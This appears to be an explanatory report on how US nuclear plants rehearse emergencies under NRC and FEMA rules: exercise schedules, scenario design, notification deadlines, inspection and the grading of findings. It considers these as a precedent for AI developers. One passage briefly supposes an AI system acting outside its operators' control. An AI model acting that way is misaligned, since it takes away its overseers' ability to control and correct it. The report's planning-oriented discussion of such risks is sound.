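# Regulator-evaluated emergency exercises at nuclear power plants, and their use as a precedent for AI developers

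## What must a nuclear plant rehearse, and who judges it?

A company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States must practise for accidents and armed attack while federal officials watch. Every two years, the company rehearses its response to an accident with the governments that would have to warn, shelter or evacuate the people living nearby. Every three years, its guards defend the plant against a trained team of mock attackers. The officials record what went wrong, and the company must correct it.

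The company that runs a nuclear plant under a federal licence is called the licensee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licence, inspects the plant, and can fine the licensee or order the reactor to shut down. The state, local and tribal governments around the plant are called the offsite authorities. They hold no nuclear licence, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), not the NRC, evaluates them.

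### Two duties with different legal roots

The accident rehearsal, called the biennial exercise, is required by the NRC's own regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Section 50.47(b) sets 16 standards for emergency plans, on subjects from staffing and communications to medical care. Standard 14 covers rehearsal. In training slides for new emergency managers, the NRC summarizes it as three obligations: hold periodic exercises that evaluate major portions of the response, hold periodic drills that develop and maintain key skills, and correct the deficiencies that either one exposes. Appendix E to Part 50 specifies who takes part and how often. FEMA's regulations, at 44 CFR Part 350, contain nearly identical standards for the offsite authorities. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), following the emergency plan is a licence condition, so a licensee that neglects its plan also breaches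 its licence. Inspectors cite most emergency preparedness violations under that section.

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years. The evaluation must include a simulated armed attack, called a force-on-force exercise, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest in the test. The mock attackers imitate the design-basis threat, which is the set of attacker characteristics that the NRC requires a plant to be able to defend against. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed revision of the security rules, plants must protect against two such threats, radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of nuclear material.

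Because the Atomic Energy Act does not specifically require emergency plans, the NRC can change the frequency of accident exercises by amending its own regulations, and it has done so once. Only Congress can change the three-year interval for force-on-force exercises.

| | Biennial exercise | Force-on-force exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that the licensee and the offsite authorities can carry out their emergency plans in a radiological accident | To show that the plant's guards and defences can withstand an attack of the kind in the design-basis threat |
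| Frequency | Every two years at each site | At least every three years at each plant |
| Participants | The licensee's emergency staff and the offsite authorities | The licensee's guards and the mock adversary force |
| Evaluator | The NRC for the licensee, FEMA for the offsite authorities | The NRC |

### Who judges whom

FEMA and the NRC both judge the biennial exercise, whereas force-on-force exercises have only one judge. FEMA's *Memorandum of Understanding Between Federal Emergency Management Agency and Nuclear Regulatory Commission* divides their responsibilities roughly at the plant boundary. FEMA assesses the offsite authorities' plans and their ability to carry them out, and sends its findings to the NRC. The NRC assesses the licensee, reviews FEMA's findings, and reaches a conclusion about the plant and its surroundings together. It then decides whether to license a reactor, let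 it keep running, or take enforcement action.

NRC inspectors evaluate how well the licensee conducted its part of the exercise. They also evaluate the critique, the licensee's own formal review of what went wrong. The agency budgets 80 to 85 hours of inspection for each exercise.

The overall legal test is reasonable assurance, which means the NRC must be confident that the licensee and the offsite authorities can and will protect the public adequately in a radiological emergency. Officials make this judgment without a pass mark or percentage. A favourable finding is not permanent. If a hurricane or large fire wrecks the roads and communications around a plant, FEMA can review whether the offsite authorities could still respond, and the NRC considers FEMA's conclusions before it lets the reactor restart.

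FEMA's role is advisory, but its advice is influential. Its staff testify as expert witnesses in NRC licensing hearings, although FEMA is not a party to them. If FEMA withdraws its approval of the offsite plans, the NRC must promptly review the reasons and document its own position. The NRC can also start its own offsite review, in consultation with FEMA, if an emergency or another obstacle prevents FEMA from delivering a finding in reasonable time.

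A county holds no NRC licence, so the NRC cannot threaten to revoke one if the county is badly prepared. The FEMA programme is voluntary for offsite authorities, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a large package of rule changes that it proposed in July 2026. The pressure therefore falls on the licensee. When FEMA identifies a serious deficiency in a county's performance, the NRC formally notifies the company and monitors its efforts to help the county fix the problem. A private firm can lose the use of its reactor because of a weakness in a public body it does not control.

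Under that arrangement, a state could block a plant's licence just by refusing to plan, so the NRC adopted what it calls the Realism Rule. An applicant facing such a refusal can still obtain a licence by showing that the deficiencies in the plans are not significant, that adequate interim measures will make up for them, or that other compelling reasons justify operation. The NRC's *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications* gives the rule's premise that state and local officials "do their best to protect the public" in a real emergency, whatever position they took beforehand.

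### Three Mile Island and the 1980 rules

The system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 one of the plant's two reactors lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but for several days state officials had to decide whether to evacuate people based on confused and contradictory information. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. At the time, a plant could hold an NRC licence even if the surrounding governments had no workable emergency plans.

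President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, and on 7 December 1979, in response to its recommendations, he gave FEMA the lead in all offsite nuclear emergency planning. FEMA and the NRC signed their first agreement on 14 January 1980. In August the NRC issued new planning rules that made a reactor's licence depend on both onsite and offsite preparedness, to be demonstrated partly through exercises.

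Before the NRC will license a new reactor to run at full power, the applicant and the offsite authorities must complete a full exercise of their plans, at present within the two years before the licence. However, the NRC can license fuel loading and operation at up to 5 percent of rated power without any finding on offsite preparedness.

### Planning zones and emergency classes

The planning zones in the 1980 scheme were older than the accident. In 1976 the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency set up a joint task force to work out how much planning the governments near a reactor should do. Its report, issued in December 1978, introduced the zones, and two of them still determine who has to prepare for what.

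In the plume exposure pathway zone, within about 10 miles of the reactor, the danger is a passing cloud of radioactive material, which people can breathe in or absorb radiation from directly. The licensee and the offsite authorities prepare to order people at once to evacuate or stay indoors and, as a supplement, to take potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid. In the ingestion pathway zone, within about 50 miles, the concern is contaminated food and water. That threat takes longer to develop, so the preparations are more routine. The NRC's training slides give the example of a list of dairy farms within 50 miles.

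These distances are meant for large conventional reactors. The NRC decides zone sizes case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors below 250 megawatts of thermal power. Since a rule change in 2023, applicants with small modular reactors have also been able to argue for a smaller zone, based on a threshold dose of 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over 96 hours. An applicant that can show people offsite would receive less than that may not need a zone at all.

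How far a response goes depends on which of four emergency classes the licensee assigns to the event. An unusual event could reduce the plant's level of safety, but no release that would call for action offsite is expected. In an alert, safety has fallen substantially or may do so, but doses from any release should stay at a small fraction of the level at which federal guidelines advise protecting the public. In a site area emergency, systems needed to protect the public have failed or probably will, but dangerous doses should not extend past the site boundary. In a general emergency, the highest class, core damage has happened or is imminent, the containment building may not hold, and doses beyond the site could exceed the guidelines.

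The licensee must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring any of the four emergency classes, and must tell the NRC immediately afterwards, within an hour at most. After a general emergency declaration, protective measures in the 10-mile zone begin promptly as a precaution, without waiting for instruments to detect radiation offsite. A wrong or late classification by control room staff therefore delays everyone who depends on it. The NRC treats classification, notification, accident assessment and the choice of protective actions as the most safety-significant parts of an emergency plan.

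### From every year to every two years

Until 1996, each licensee had to exercise its onsite plan every year, although the offsite authorities took part only every second year. In December 1992, the Virginia Electric and Power Company petitioned the NRC to drop the exercise in the years when the offsite authorities did not take part. The utility argued that the extra exercise took a great deal of effort, mattered little to safety, and only confirmed an existing capability. It also pointed out that FEMA's regulations set a different frequency for the offsite authorities, and that another NRC rule already provided for an independent review of each licensee's programme.

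The NRC received 18 letters on its draft rule. Fifteen supported it, 13 of them from utilities and their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. *Final Amendments to 10 CFR Part 50* (Taylor, 1996), the staff paper that put the change to the commissioners, quotes Pennsylvania's warning that "a 2-year gap will lessen proficiency". The Clean Water Fund of North Carolina, an environmental group, objected to halving the number of exercises because, it argued, people near a plant were entitled to the strictest protection. Illinois had also opposed the petition, but accepted the change after the NRC added a requirement for drills between exercises.

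That compromise became the NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements*, in force since 15 July 1996. The licensee now exercises its onsite plan every two years and may combine this with the offsite authorities' exercise. Between exercises it must hold drills, at least one of which must combine several of the main functions, such as managing the response, assessing the accident, deciding on protective actions and repairing the plant. The licensee must let state and local governments inside the 10-mile zone join these drills if they ask.

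The NRC based the two-year interval on 14 years of experience evaluating exercises, but it offered no measurement of how fast skills fade. When a commenter asked how staff turnover would affect local teams over two years, the agency gave no turnover figures and replied that more training would follow if preparedness slipped. It made a stronger case for the drills. Many licensees had been using their annual exercise to play through yet another severe accident, and controllers (the people who feed information to participants and keep events on course) would step in to keep the accident going. In a drill, instructors can coach the staff and let them solve the problem. The NRC did not present the change as a way to save money, and it cautioned licensees not to expect much less inspection.

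The rules are changing again, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025 and directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The July 2026 package is part of that revision. In the announcement by the NRC (2026), the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal would generally set the inner zone at about 2 to 10 miles and replace the fixed 50-mile zone with a general duty to plan for contaminated food and water. Reactors below 300 megawatts could have a zone that stops at the site boundary. For those plants the NRC would no longer need FEMA's findings, which would remove half of the present system of judgment. An existing plant could also apply to shrink its zone, but only after the offsite authorities had agreed.

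The package would also remove the rule that people with no responsibility for a licensee's emergency programme must periodically review all of it. The NRC considers this review redundant because its own oversight has since developed. But the Virginia utility cited the same independent review in 1992 as a reason to hold exercises less often. If the NRC drops the review, the evaluated exercise will have to serve as a more important check on the programme.

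None of this was law by late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had just completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, on a different subject. The proposed revision of the security rules dates from June 2026 and also aims to reduce burdens on licensees. It cannot change the three-year interval in section 170D.

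A nuclear licensee must rehearse for severe emergencies in front of people who can act on what they see. The companies that train the most capable AI models, called AI developers here, could also face emergencies that spread beyond their premises, such as the theft of a model or a system acting outside its operators' control. Could a government require AI developers to hold similar rehearsals, and which parts of the nuclear system would be worth copying?

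## How is an emergency exercise planned and run?

A biennial exercise follows a scenario, a sequence of simulated events that the participants must respond to. Section IV.F.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, which contains most of the NRC's rules on exercises at existing plants, requires the licensee to send the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. The section does not mention NRC approval of the scenario.

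The exercise has to test whether the emergency procedures have the right steps and timing, whether the equipment, communications networks and public alert system work, and whether staff know their duties. It must cover as much of the licensee, state and local emergency plans as is reasonably achievable without requiring the public to take part.

### Who takes part, and where

The licensee's emergency staff work from five places, and every exercise must give them the opportunity to show key skills in each one:

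- In the control room, operators run the reactor and make the first decisions. The NRC accepts a simulator of the plant for any exercise.
- In the technical support centre, on the site, engineers and managers analyse the accident and advise the operators.
- In the operations support centre, also on the site, repair and radiation survey teams wait for assignments.
- In the emergency operations facility, senior staff assess doses offsite and deal with the governments. It must stand 10 to 25 miles from the reactor, or closer if the licensee keeps a backup within that band.
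- In the joint information centre, the licensee and the governments brief the press.

Offsite authorities must participate fully in an exercise every two years. Officials must physically carry out their duties, and the governments and the licensee must mobilize enough people and equipment to show that they could handle the accident. A state or county with duties at several plants participates fully at one site every two years and at least partially at the others. Partial participation tests only whether officials can decide on protective actions and communicate with each other and the licensee, so it requires far fewer people in the field.

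When two companies run reactors on the same or adjoining sites and depend on the same county agencies, each must exercise its onsite plan every two years but joins the offsite exercise only every four years. If a state or county refuses to take part in emergency planning, the licensee holds the exercise with whichever governments are willing.

NRC staff also practise their own emergency response, separately from the inspectors who evaluate the licensee. Headquarters and regional staff typically join four full-scale exercises a year, according to the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*. The United States has more than 50 plant sites, each holding an exercise every two years, so this is roughly one exercise in six or seven. In the others, the licensee practises without most of the federal officials it would talk to in a real accident.

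Between biennial exercises, the licensee holds smaller drills, which the NRC introduced in 1996. The licensee does not have to open all of its response centres for a drill, and can concentrate on whatever its staff most need to practise.

### Five elements in eight years

A licensee could satisfy a two-year rule by repeating much the same accident each time. Appendix E therefore groups exercises into cycles of eight calendar years, and within each cycle the scenarios must include all of the following:

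1. Hostile action, meaning a violent attack on the plant.
2. No radioactive release, or one so small that the public needs no protection.
3. An event that starts as a site area emergency or general emergency, or escalates to one rapidly.
4. The use of the plant's strategies for extreme damage, which are meant to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after an explosion or fire has destroyed a large area of the plant.
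5. Offsite resources, such as local fire crews, working together with the plant's own responders.

A site holds four biennial exercises in eight years, so at least one must cover two elements. Planners can combine elements fairly naturally, since an attack on a plant would bring in local police and might not release any radiation. The licensee must keep a record of which scenario covered each element. Varying the scenarios also helps the licensee follow a separate rule against scenarios that participants can anticipate.

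The NRC required every site to hold its first hostile action exercise by the end of 2015, and each site's first cycle began in the year it held that exercise. A site that held it in 2015 is now in its second cycle, which runs from 2023 to 2030.

In each cycle, every state with a plant should take full part at least once in a hostile action exercise and at least once in the part of an exercise that deals with contaminated food and water. States with several plants should rotate this participation among them.

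*REP Exercise Requirements*, a guide from Minnesota Homeland Security and Emergency Management, describes some of the work involved. The food and water phase takes an extra day. Officials decide which foods to restrict and when people may return home, field teams take samples after the plume has passed, and laboratories analyse them. Some counties within 50 miles of the plant take part, and federal agencies such as the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration may also participate. For a hostile action exercise, local responders must also set up a command post near the plant and show that they know how to use radiation badges and potassium iodide there.

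### Writing the scenario and agreeing the terms

FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2015) takes planners through the stages of an exercise: scheduling, preplanning, drafting the documents, holding planning meetings, running the exercise and writing the report afterwards. It also includes a checklist for reviewing scenarios.

The people being tested do much of this work. According to FEMA's *Federal Assistance for Offsite Radiological Emergency Preparedness and Planning* (2025), participants hold planning meetings to develop the scenario. In Minnesota, the state and the licensee write it together and send it to FEMA's regional office for review. The package contains a timeline of the main events, a narrative, weather data and forecasts, and figures for the simulated release and the doses it would cause. It also contains the injects, which are pieces of information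 that controllers give participants during the exercise, such as a report of a blocked road.

Planners in Minnesota first agree which of FEMA's evaluation criteria the exercise will cover, then devise an accident serious enough to make people perform the tasks those criteria assess. This is efficient because evaluators travel to the site to see particular tasks performed. However, the simulated accident is therefore not representative of the accidents a plant is likely to have. In Minnesota's standard exercise, conditions worsen all day until the licensee declares a general emergency.

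At the planning meetings, the participants also negotiate an extent-of-play agreement. Oregon OEM's *ExTAP Guidance Document*, a state guide to exercises of all kinds, defines this as a formal written agreement on how far each organization will take part. Organizations can spare different amounts of staff time and want different things from an exercise. According to an article in Domestic Preparedness, a federal programme for communities near chemical weapons stockpiles used such agreements to reconcile these differences. The parties agreed on the scope of the exercise, how much each organization would do, how they would coordinate, and how they would evaluate the results.

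Suppose a county would need 60 buses to evacuate its schools. The agreement might require staff to phone the bus company and confirm how many drivers are available, but not to send any buses. The evaluator then knows not to mark the county down for the missing buses, and the county knows weeks ahead which tasks it must perform and which it only has to describe.

FEMA limits the parties' choices by attaching extent-of-play terms to its own criteria. It revised some of these terms when it replaced a September 2001 notice, and said then that it would evaluate every facility in the first exercise under the new criteria to obtain a baseline.

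Participants perform many tasks at a different time from the main exercise. Minnesota's guide attributes this to a shortage of controllers and evaluators and to the exercise's limited length. Hospitals treat a mock contaminated patient, reception centres check evacuees, vehicles and pets for radiation, and schools demonstrate how they would move or shelter their pupils. Evaluators can examine each task more closely this way, but a county that performs the tasks on separate days has not shown that it has enough staff to do them all at once, as a real evacuation would require.

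### Controllers and evaluators

The participants who respond to the simulated emergency are called players. Besides giving them information, controllers play the roles of absent organizations, according to the State of Oregon's guidance on exercises in general. Controllers may also prompt a player to act if the exercise would otherwise stall.

Much of the controllers' work is to supply what the players would see for themselves in a real accident. A survey team that drives out to measure radiation will find none, so a controller gives it the scenario's readings for that place and time. Other controllers pose as reporters at a press briefing. Callers to the public hotline pass on rumours, to test whether staff notice a pattern and correct it.

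Evaluators observe and record the exercise without steering it. At each offsite location, such as a county's emergency operations centre, FEMA's evaluators work from lists of capability targets. Each target may have as many as 10 criteria; the one for recommending protective actions has six. Offsite authorities should demonstrate the most basic capabilities in every exercise, and others at least once every eight years.

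The scenario must be kept from the players, though controllers and evaluators need to know it. The *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise Program Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024), a template from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), follows the usual federal practice of giving the handbook that contains the scenario only to designated controllers and evaluators. At a nuclear plant, the licensee's and the state's own staff write the scenario, so its secrecy depends largely on the discipline of those two organizations.

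### Two 15-minute clocks

Appendix E requires the licensee's staff to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes, and then to notify the state and local governments within another 15.

The first period begins when the plant's instruments show that conditions have crossed an emergency action level. This is a preset threshold, such as a pressure inside the containment building, that determines which emergency class applies. The licensee agreed on the original thresholds with the state and local governments, and the NRC approved them. The period starts when the information becomes available to the operators, even if they don't notice it, so if they overlook a reading for 10 minutes, they have five minutes left.

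Operators must declare the emergency as soon as they have identified the right class, even if the 15 minutes are not up. They may not use the time to try to repair the fault so that they can avoid declaring. The rule allows them to take urgent safety measures first, provided that delaying the declaration does not deprive the offsite authorities of their chance to protect the public.

The second period begins with the declaration. In a general emergency, the licensee also recommends protective actions, such as evacuating certain areas or staying indoors. It must base the recommendation partly on evacuation time estimates, which are studies of how long people would take to leave each part of the 10-mile zone. The licensee cannot order anyone to move, so state and local officials decide what the public should do and when to activate the sirens or phone alerts.

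Appendix E sets no deadline for those officials' decision. The licensee must show that the officials can decide promptly, and the alert system's design objective is to give the initial warning across the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes. In the most urgent cases, officials should be able to warn the public within 15 minutes of hearing from the licensee. According to the regulation, most events should leave them considerably longer to judge whether a warning is needed.

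### An invented exercise day

The plant and the accident below are imaginary. The plant has one reactor, and two counties lie within its 10-mile zone. The sequence follows Appendix E and the pattern in Minnesota's guide.

| Time | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Operators begin a shift in the simulator. Controllers and evaluators take their places there and in the county buildings. | |
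| 08:20 | The simulator shows a coolant leak that crosses the threshold for an alert. | The first clock starts. |
| 08:31 | The shift manager declares an alert. | The licensee has used 11 of its 15 minutes. The second clock starts. |
| 08:40 | The licensee notifies the state and both counties, and then the NRC. Its staff open the response centres, and the counties open theirs. | The licensee has used 9 of its 15 minutes. |
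| 09:45 | A cooling pump fails. The licensee declares a site area emergency at 09:56 and notifies the governments at 10:05. | Both clocks run again for the new class. |
| 10:20 | A controller informs one county that its main radio link is dead. Staff switch to another system. | Backup communications |
| 11:10 | Readings show damage to the core and rising pressure in the containment building. They cross the threshold for a general emergency. | The first clock starts for the third time. |
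| 11:22 | The licensee's emergency director declares a general emergency. | 12 of 15 minutes |
| 11:33 | The licensee notifies the governments. It recommends evacuating everyone within two miles, and people up to five miles away downwind. | 11 of 15 minutes, and the protective action recommendation |
| 11:39 | State and county officials confer, accept the recommendation and decide to warn the public. | The offsite decision |
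| 11:46 | County staff complete the steps for sounding the sirens and sending a message, but simulate the final activation. | The warning comes 13 minutes after notification. The design objective is about 15. |
| 12:10 | A controller reports that a truck has overturned on the main evacuation route. Sheriff's deputies work out a detour. | Traffic control |
| 12:30 | Field teams track the plume using readings from controllers. Mock reporters question officials, and hotline callers repeat a false rumour. | Dose assessment and public information |
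| 14:30 | Controllers end the exercise. The licensee begins its critique. | |

The important interval is the 36 minutes from 11:10, when the instruments first showed a general emergency, to 11:46, when the warning would have reached the public. It would have lasted 45 minutes if the licensee had used all the time allowed under both limits and the officials had then needed the full 15 minutes.

The staffing, phone calls, emergency classification and decisions were real, and those are the parts of a response most likely to fail through confusion, as they did at Three Mile Island. Nobody in either county evacuated, and no siren had to sound. An exercise is therefore much weaker evidence about how thousands of drivers would behave, which planners can only estimate.

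If participants perform badly enough in an exercise, the NRC can require a remedial exercise, in which they repeat the parts they did not adequately demonstrate.

### A different approach for new reactors

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) added another set of rules to the agency's regulations, in section 50.160. Since December 2023, applicants and licensees have been able to choose these rules for small modular reactors below 1,000 megawatts of thermal power, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that do not generate power.

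Appendix E prescribes in detail what a licensee must have and do. Under the "performance-based" alternative, the licensee must demonstrate an effective response but has more freedom in how it organizes one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* lists the functions that the emergency team must be able to demonstrate in drills or exercises. These functions include classifying the event, recommending protective actions, communicating, commanding the response, and assessing radiation. The team must also critique its performance and correct what went wrong.

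The licensee measures its own performance continuously. By the start of each calendar quarter, it must have a complete list of performance objectives for that quarter and keep records of the objectives and associated metrics for the previous eight quarters. An inspector can therefore review two years of results as well as the single day of the biennial exercise. However, the licensee chooses many of the measures itself, and routine drills are easier to do well in than a large exercise with outside governments.

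Section 50.160 drops some of the fixed requirements. It requires an initial exercise within two years before the operating licence is issued or fuel is loaded, but sets no interval for repeating it. It also omits the two 15-minute limits, the 60-day deadline for scenarios and the eight-year cycle. If the emergency planning zone extends beyond the site boundary, the licensee's emergency plan must describe an exercise programme that includes the offsite organizations and state how quickly the licensee will notify them. The NRC reviews that plan, so it can still require specific numbers, but only plant by plant.

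### The proposal to open it to every plant

The NRC's July 2026 package would make section 50.160 available to all reactors. An existing plant could apply for a licence amendment to follow it instead of Appendix E, and could also apply to switch back.

The NRC argues that the basic functions of an emergency response are much the same at every kind of facility, and that applicants should not need exemptions to use a suitable set of rules. It has considered a performance-based approach since 2006, and its early work included large reactors. It left large reactors out in 2023 because they already had a workable system and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it.

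This is a reasonable case for flexibility, but it leaves out part of the original justification. The 2023 rule gave small and novel reactors flexibility because accidents in them should develop more slowly and release less radioactive material. Large conventional reactors do not have those advantages. Their fixed 15-minute limits exist because an accident may leave little time to respond, and a licensee would need to replace those limits with something equally strict in its own plan.

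The proposal would also change several rules that shape exercises:

- New plants would no longer have to complete their initial exercise within two years before licensing or fuel loading. The NRC wants to spare companies a repeat if construction runs late. The cost is that a delayed plant could start up on the strength of an older exercise, after some of the people who took part have left.
- A new reactor beside an existing one could count a single exercise both as its own initial exercise and as the existing plant's regular one, if their emergency plans are similar.
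- Officials could do without a designated backup for warning the public if their main system already uses several channels at once. FEMA's national alert system, for example, can reach phones, radio and television together.
- Licensees would update their evacuation time estimates after each ten-yearly census, and would no longer have to check population changes every year in between.

None of this has changed the two-year duty so far. The NRC published the proposal on 16 July and took comments until 31 August. The final rule is planned for 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which was compiled from the agency's schedule.

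If the NRC adopts the package as proposed, large plants that stay under Appendix E would apparently still have to hold an exercise every two years, since the NRC still calls this a requirement in its explanation. The NRC would decide case by case how much of Appendix E applies to reactors that have no planning zone or whose zone ends at the site boundary. If a plant moved to section 50.160, regulation would no longer set the interval between exercises, and any interval would come from the plant's emergency plan.

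That plan might also become easier to change. At present, a licensee must assess whether any change would make its emergency plan less effective and, if so, get the NRC's approval first. Under the proposal, it would have to do this only for changes to staffing, facilities and the most safety-significant functions, such as classification and notification. Exercises are not among these, and for any other change the licensee would only have to confirm that it still complied with the regulations. A plant under section 50.160 might therefore be able to hold exercises every four years instead of every two without asking the NRC first, unless the agency had made the interval a separate condition of the licence.

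The offsite authorities would limit this. FEMA's regulations, which the NRC cannot amend, separately require participating states to hold a joint exercise with the licensee every two years. States that stay in the voluntary programme will therefore still need the licensee to take part, whatever the interval in its own plan. FEMA can grant relief for unusual hardship, as it might during a pandemic.

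## How is an emergency exercise graded?

When the NRC grades a biennial exercise, the licensee's critique can matter more than how well the emergency staff performed. If a shift manager declares a general emergency too late, the licensee loses one mark in a running score. If the critique then overlooks the late declaration, the NRC can issue a finding, which is a formal judgment that performance fell short.

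### What the inspectors do

Inspectors work from Inspection Procedure 71114.01, the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026). Before the exercise, they read the emergency plan and check the licensee's recent drill scores for failures or worsening trends. If notifications have gone badly in drills, they make sure someone can watch them during the exercise. The licensee's staff brief them on the scenario, any late changes to it, and how the licensee will judge whether each action was timely and accurate. The inspectors also need to know when the critique will be finished. The NRC considers it complete once senior managers have seen the draft conclusions and the licensee has documented their questions.

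During the exercise, the inspectors focus on classification, notification, dose assessment and protective action recommendations. They also check whether each response centre has its minimum staff and is ready to take over within the time stated in the emergency plan. Some inspectors follow repair teams into the plant. They pay less attention to ordinary trade skills, such as an electrician's wiring, because workers learn those outside the emergency programme.

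Inspectors are not allowed to talk to the players. The NRC also warns them against "hovering" where a decision is due, since that could alert the players to an upcoming event. Inspectors also watch the controllers, who should give players only the information they have earned, for example by checking an instrument or asking the right question. If a controller prompts a player towards the right answer, the licensee may lose the mark for that task, and the prompt may hide a weakness that the critique should have caught.

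In a hostile action exercise, the inspectors also look at how the licensee works with the local responders' command post. The licensee should promptly send people there who understand plant operations, radiation protection and security. It must also show how it would protect its workers, for example by dispersing the reactor operators or sheltering staff away from likely targets. Because these exercises need many people, participants may talk through some actions instead of performing them.

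After the exercise, the inspectors meet to compile their own list of weaknesses. They also watch the players assess their own performance and the licensee's evaluators discuss what they saw, although the licensee can ask them to stay out of some of these sessions. The inspectors must not reveal anything on their list until managers have approved the licensee's critique, even if the draft already agrees with it. They then compare their list with the critique. If the critique has left something out, the inspectors first verify the facts, including what people did in rooms the inspectors were not watching.

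The inspectors also check whether old weaknesses have come back. They look at the history of similar errors over a whole inspection cycle, because one repeat or one success does not prove whether the licensee's corrective action worked. A success, for example, may have come from a single well-drilled team.

The inspectors then decide whether the exercise supports a conclusion of reasonable assurance. If it does not, they consider whether the NRC should require a remedial exercise. At a public meeting held by FEMA, the lead inspector gives a preliminary opinion on the exercise but may not announce possible findings about the critique. Finally, the inspectors review any serious offsite problems FEMA has identified and make sure the licensee knows about them. They normally accept FEMA's findings as stated.

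### What changed in 2026

The current procedure took effect on 1 July 2026 and replaced a version from 2016. It is part of an overhaul of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000 to inspect and rate operating plants. The agency's staff proposed the overhaul to the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), and the commissioners approved it on 25 March (*Staff Requirements*, Herrera, 2026).

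Under the approved plan, the NRC merged the separate procedure for hostile action exercises into Inspection Procedure 71114.01. Inspectors may now skip an emergency operations facility that a company shares among several plants if the NRC has already inspected it in the same period. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-029* (2026) also lists new guidance on judging how well a licensee finds and fixes its problems.

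The cuts to other emergency preparedness inspections matter more. King estimated that routine emergency preparedness inspection would fall from 144 to 63 hours a year at each site. An exercise inspection takes 80 to 85 hours every two years, which averages 40 to 43 hours a year, or about two-thirds of the 63. Inspectors will evaluate drills, changes to emergency plans and the upkeep of the programme every two years instead of every year.

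King justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved record since 2000 and the lack of significant problems in the areas the NRC would inspect less often. The same paper lists the drawbacks, including that inspectors could take longer to notice early signs of declining performance. The staff plan to assess the effects by December 2028.

### Why a missed error can count for more than the error

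The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines a weakness as performance that would prevent the licensee from carrying out its emergency plan effectively in a real emergency. Smaller mistakes do not count as weaknesses. If a colleague notices a mistake and corrects it during the exercise, the NRC regards the correction as a strength of the organization.

A licensee that uses its critique to identify a weakness and enters the weakness in its corrective action system normally receives no finding. If the critique misses the weakness, the licensee has breached planning standard 14, which requires it to correct the deficiencies that exercises expose.

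The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. An exercise is supposed to expose weaknesses, and if the NRC penalized licensees for reporting them, their staff might stop improving. The NRC also relies on licensees to score their own drills. A licensee that fails to recognize an error in a large exercise, with many evaluators present, casts doubt on the scores it reports from drills that no inspector attended.

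As a result, a very poor performance can receive a less serious finding than a flawed critique. If the staff perform so badly that the NRC cannot find reasonable assurance and requires a remedial exercise, NRC guidance ranks that performance as a green finding, the lowest colour. A critique that overlooks one late emergency declaration can earn a white finding, the next colour up. The colours alone are therefore a poor guide to how well the staff performed, though the licensee in the first case still has to repeat the exercise.

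The protection for self-reported weaknesses covers people's performance but not faults in the plan or procedures. If a shift manager correctly follows a faulty procedure and so declares the wrong emergency class, the NRC treats the procedure as a breach of the rules no matter who discovers it. Licensees must also fix the weaknesses they report. If a weakness in classification, notification or protective action recommendations recurs because the licensee did not correct it, the NRC can issue a white finding.

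I'll-record-it-and-move-on is therefore not a safe strategy for a licensee, but the system still depends heavily on what people notice.

A small inspection team cannot watch every room. If the inspectors and the licensee's evaluators all miss the same error, nobody records or corrects it.

### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC ranks findings by colour according to their significance for public safety.

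| Colour | Significance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | A critique misses the fact that staff chose the right emergency class on the basis of faulty information. |
| White | Low to moderate | The critique of a full-scale exercise misses a late classification. |
| Yellow | Substantial | The licensee's process would fail to produce necessary evacuation or sheltering recommendations for areas within five miles. |
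| Red | High | No critique finding ranks this high. |

Under the NRC flowchart, a missed weakness is white if it occurred in a full-scale drill or exercise, involved one of the most safety-significant functions, and counted as a failure in the licensee's running score. Every other critique finding is green. Under the accompanying examples, which are slightly broader, a missed weakness is also white if it harmed one of those functions during the evaluated exercise.

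Yellow findings come from more basic faults in the emergency plan, and the colour can depend on distance from the plant. If the process for recommending protective actions would fail for people within five miles, the finding is yellow. If it would fail only for people between five and 10 miles away, the finding is white, and if it would fail only for people beyond the 10-mile planning zone, the finding is green. The NRC generally ranks failures during real emergencies higher than faults found beforehand, and bases the colour of those failures mainly on the emergency class and the function that failed.

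Findings that may be white or higher go through a special review, which the NRC describes in *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026). According to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided in January 2026 that white findings would no longer count towards a plant's overall rating if the licensee identified them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* describes this as an incentive for licensees to look for their own problems. The change will seldom help a licensee whose critique missed an error, because an NRC inspector has usually found the error in those cases.

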